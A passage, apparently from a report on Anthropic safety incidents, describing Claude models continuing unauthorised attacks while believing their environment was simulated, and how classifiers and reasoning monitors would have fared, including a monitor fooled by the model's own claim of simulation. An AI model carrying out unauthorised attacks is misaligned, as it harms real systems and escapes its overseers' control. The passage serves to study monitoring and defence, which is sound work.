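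Clearer limits helped in some cases. When Anthropic replayed parts of one incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 kept going as the evidence that it was on the real internet grew stronger, and stopped only when that evidence was unmistakable.

Anthropic then checked which safeguards would have worked, and found that the classifiers that normally accompany Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model had written repeatedly that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to judge that no real harm was taking place. A monitor that relies on an agent's account of its situation can repeat the agent's mistakes, so it also needs independent evidence, such as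 a record of which computers the agent contacted.
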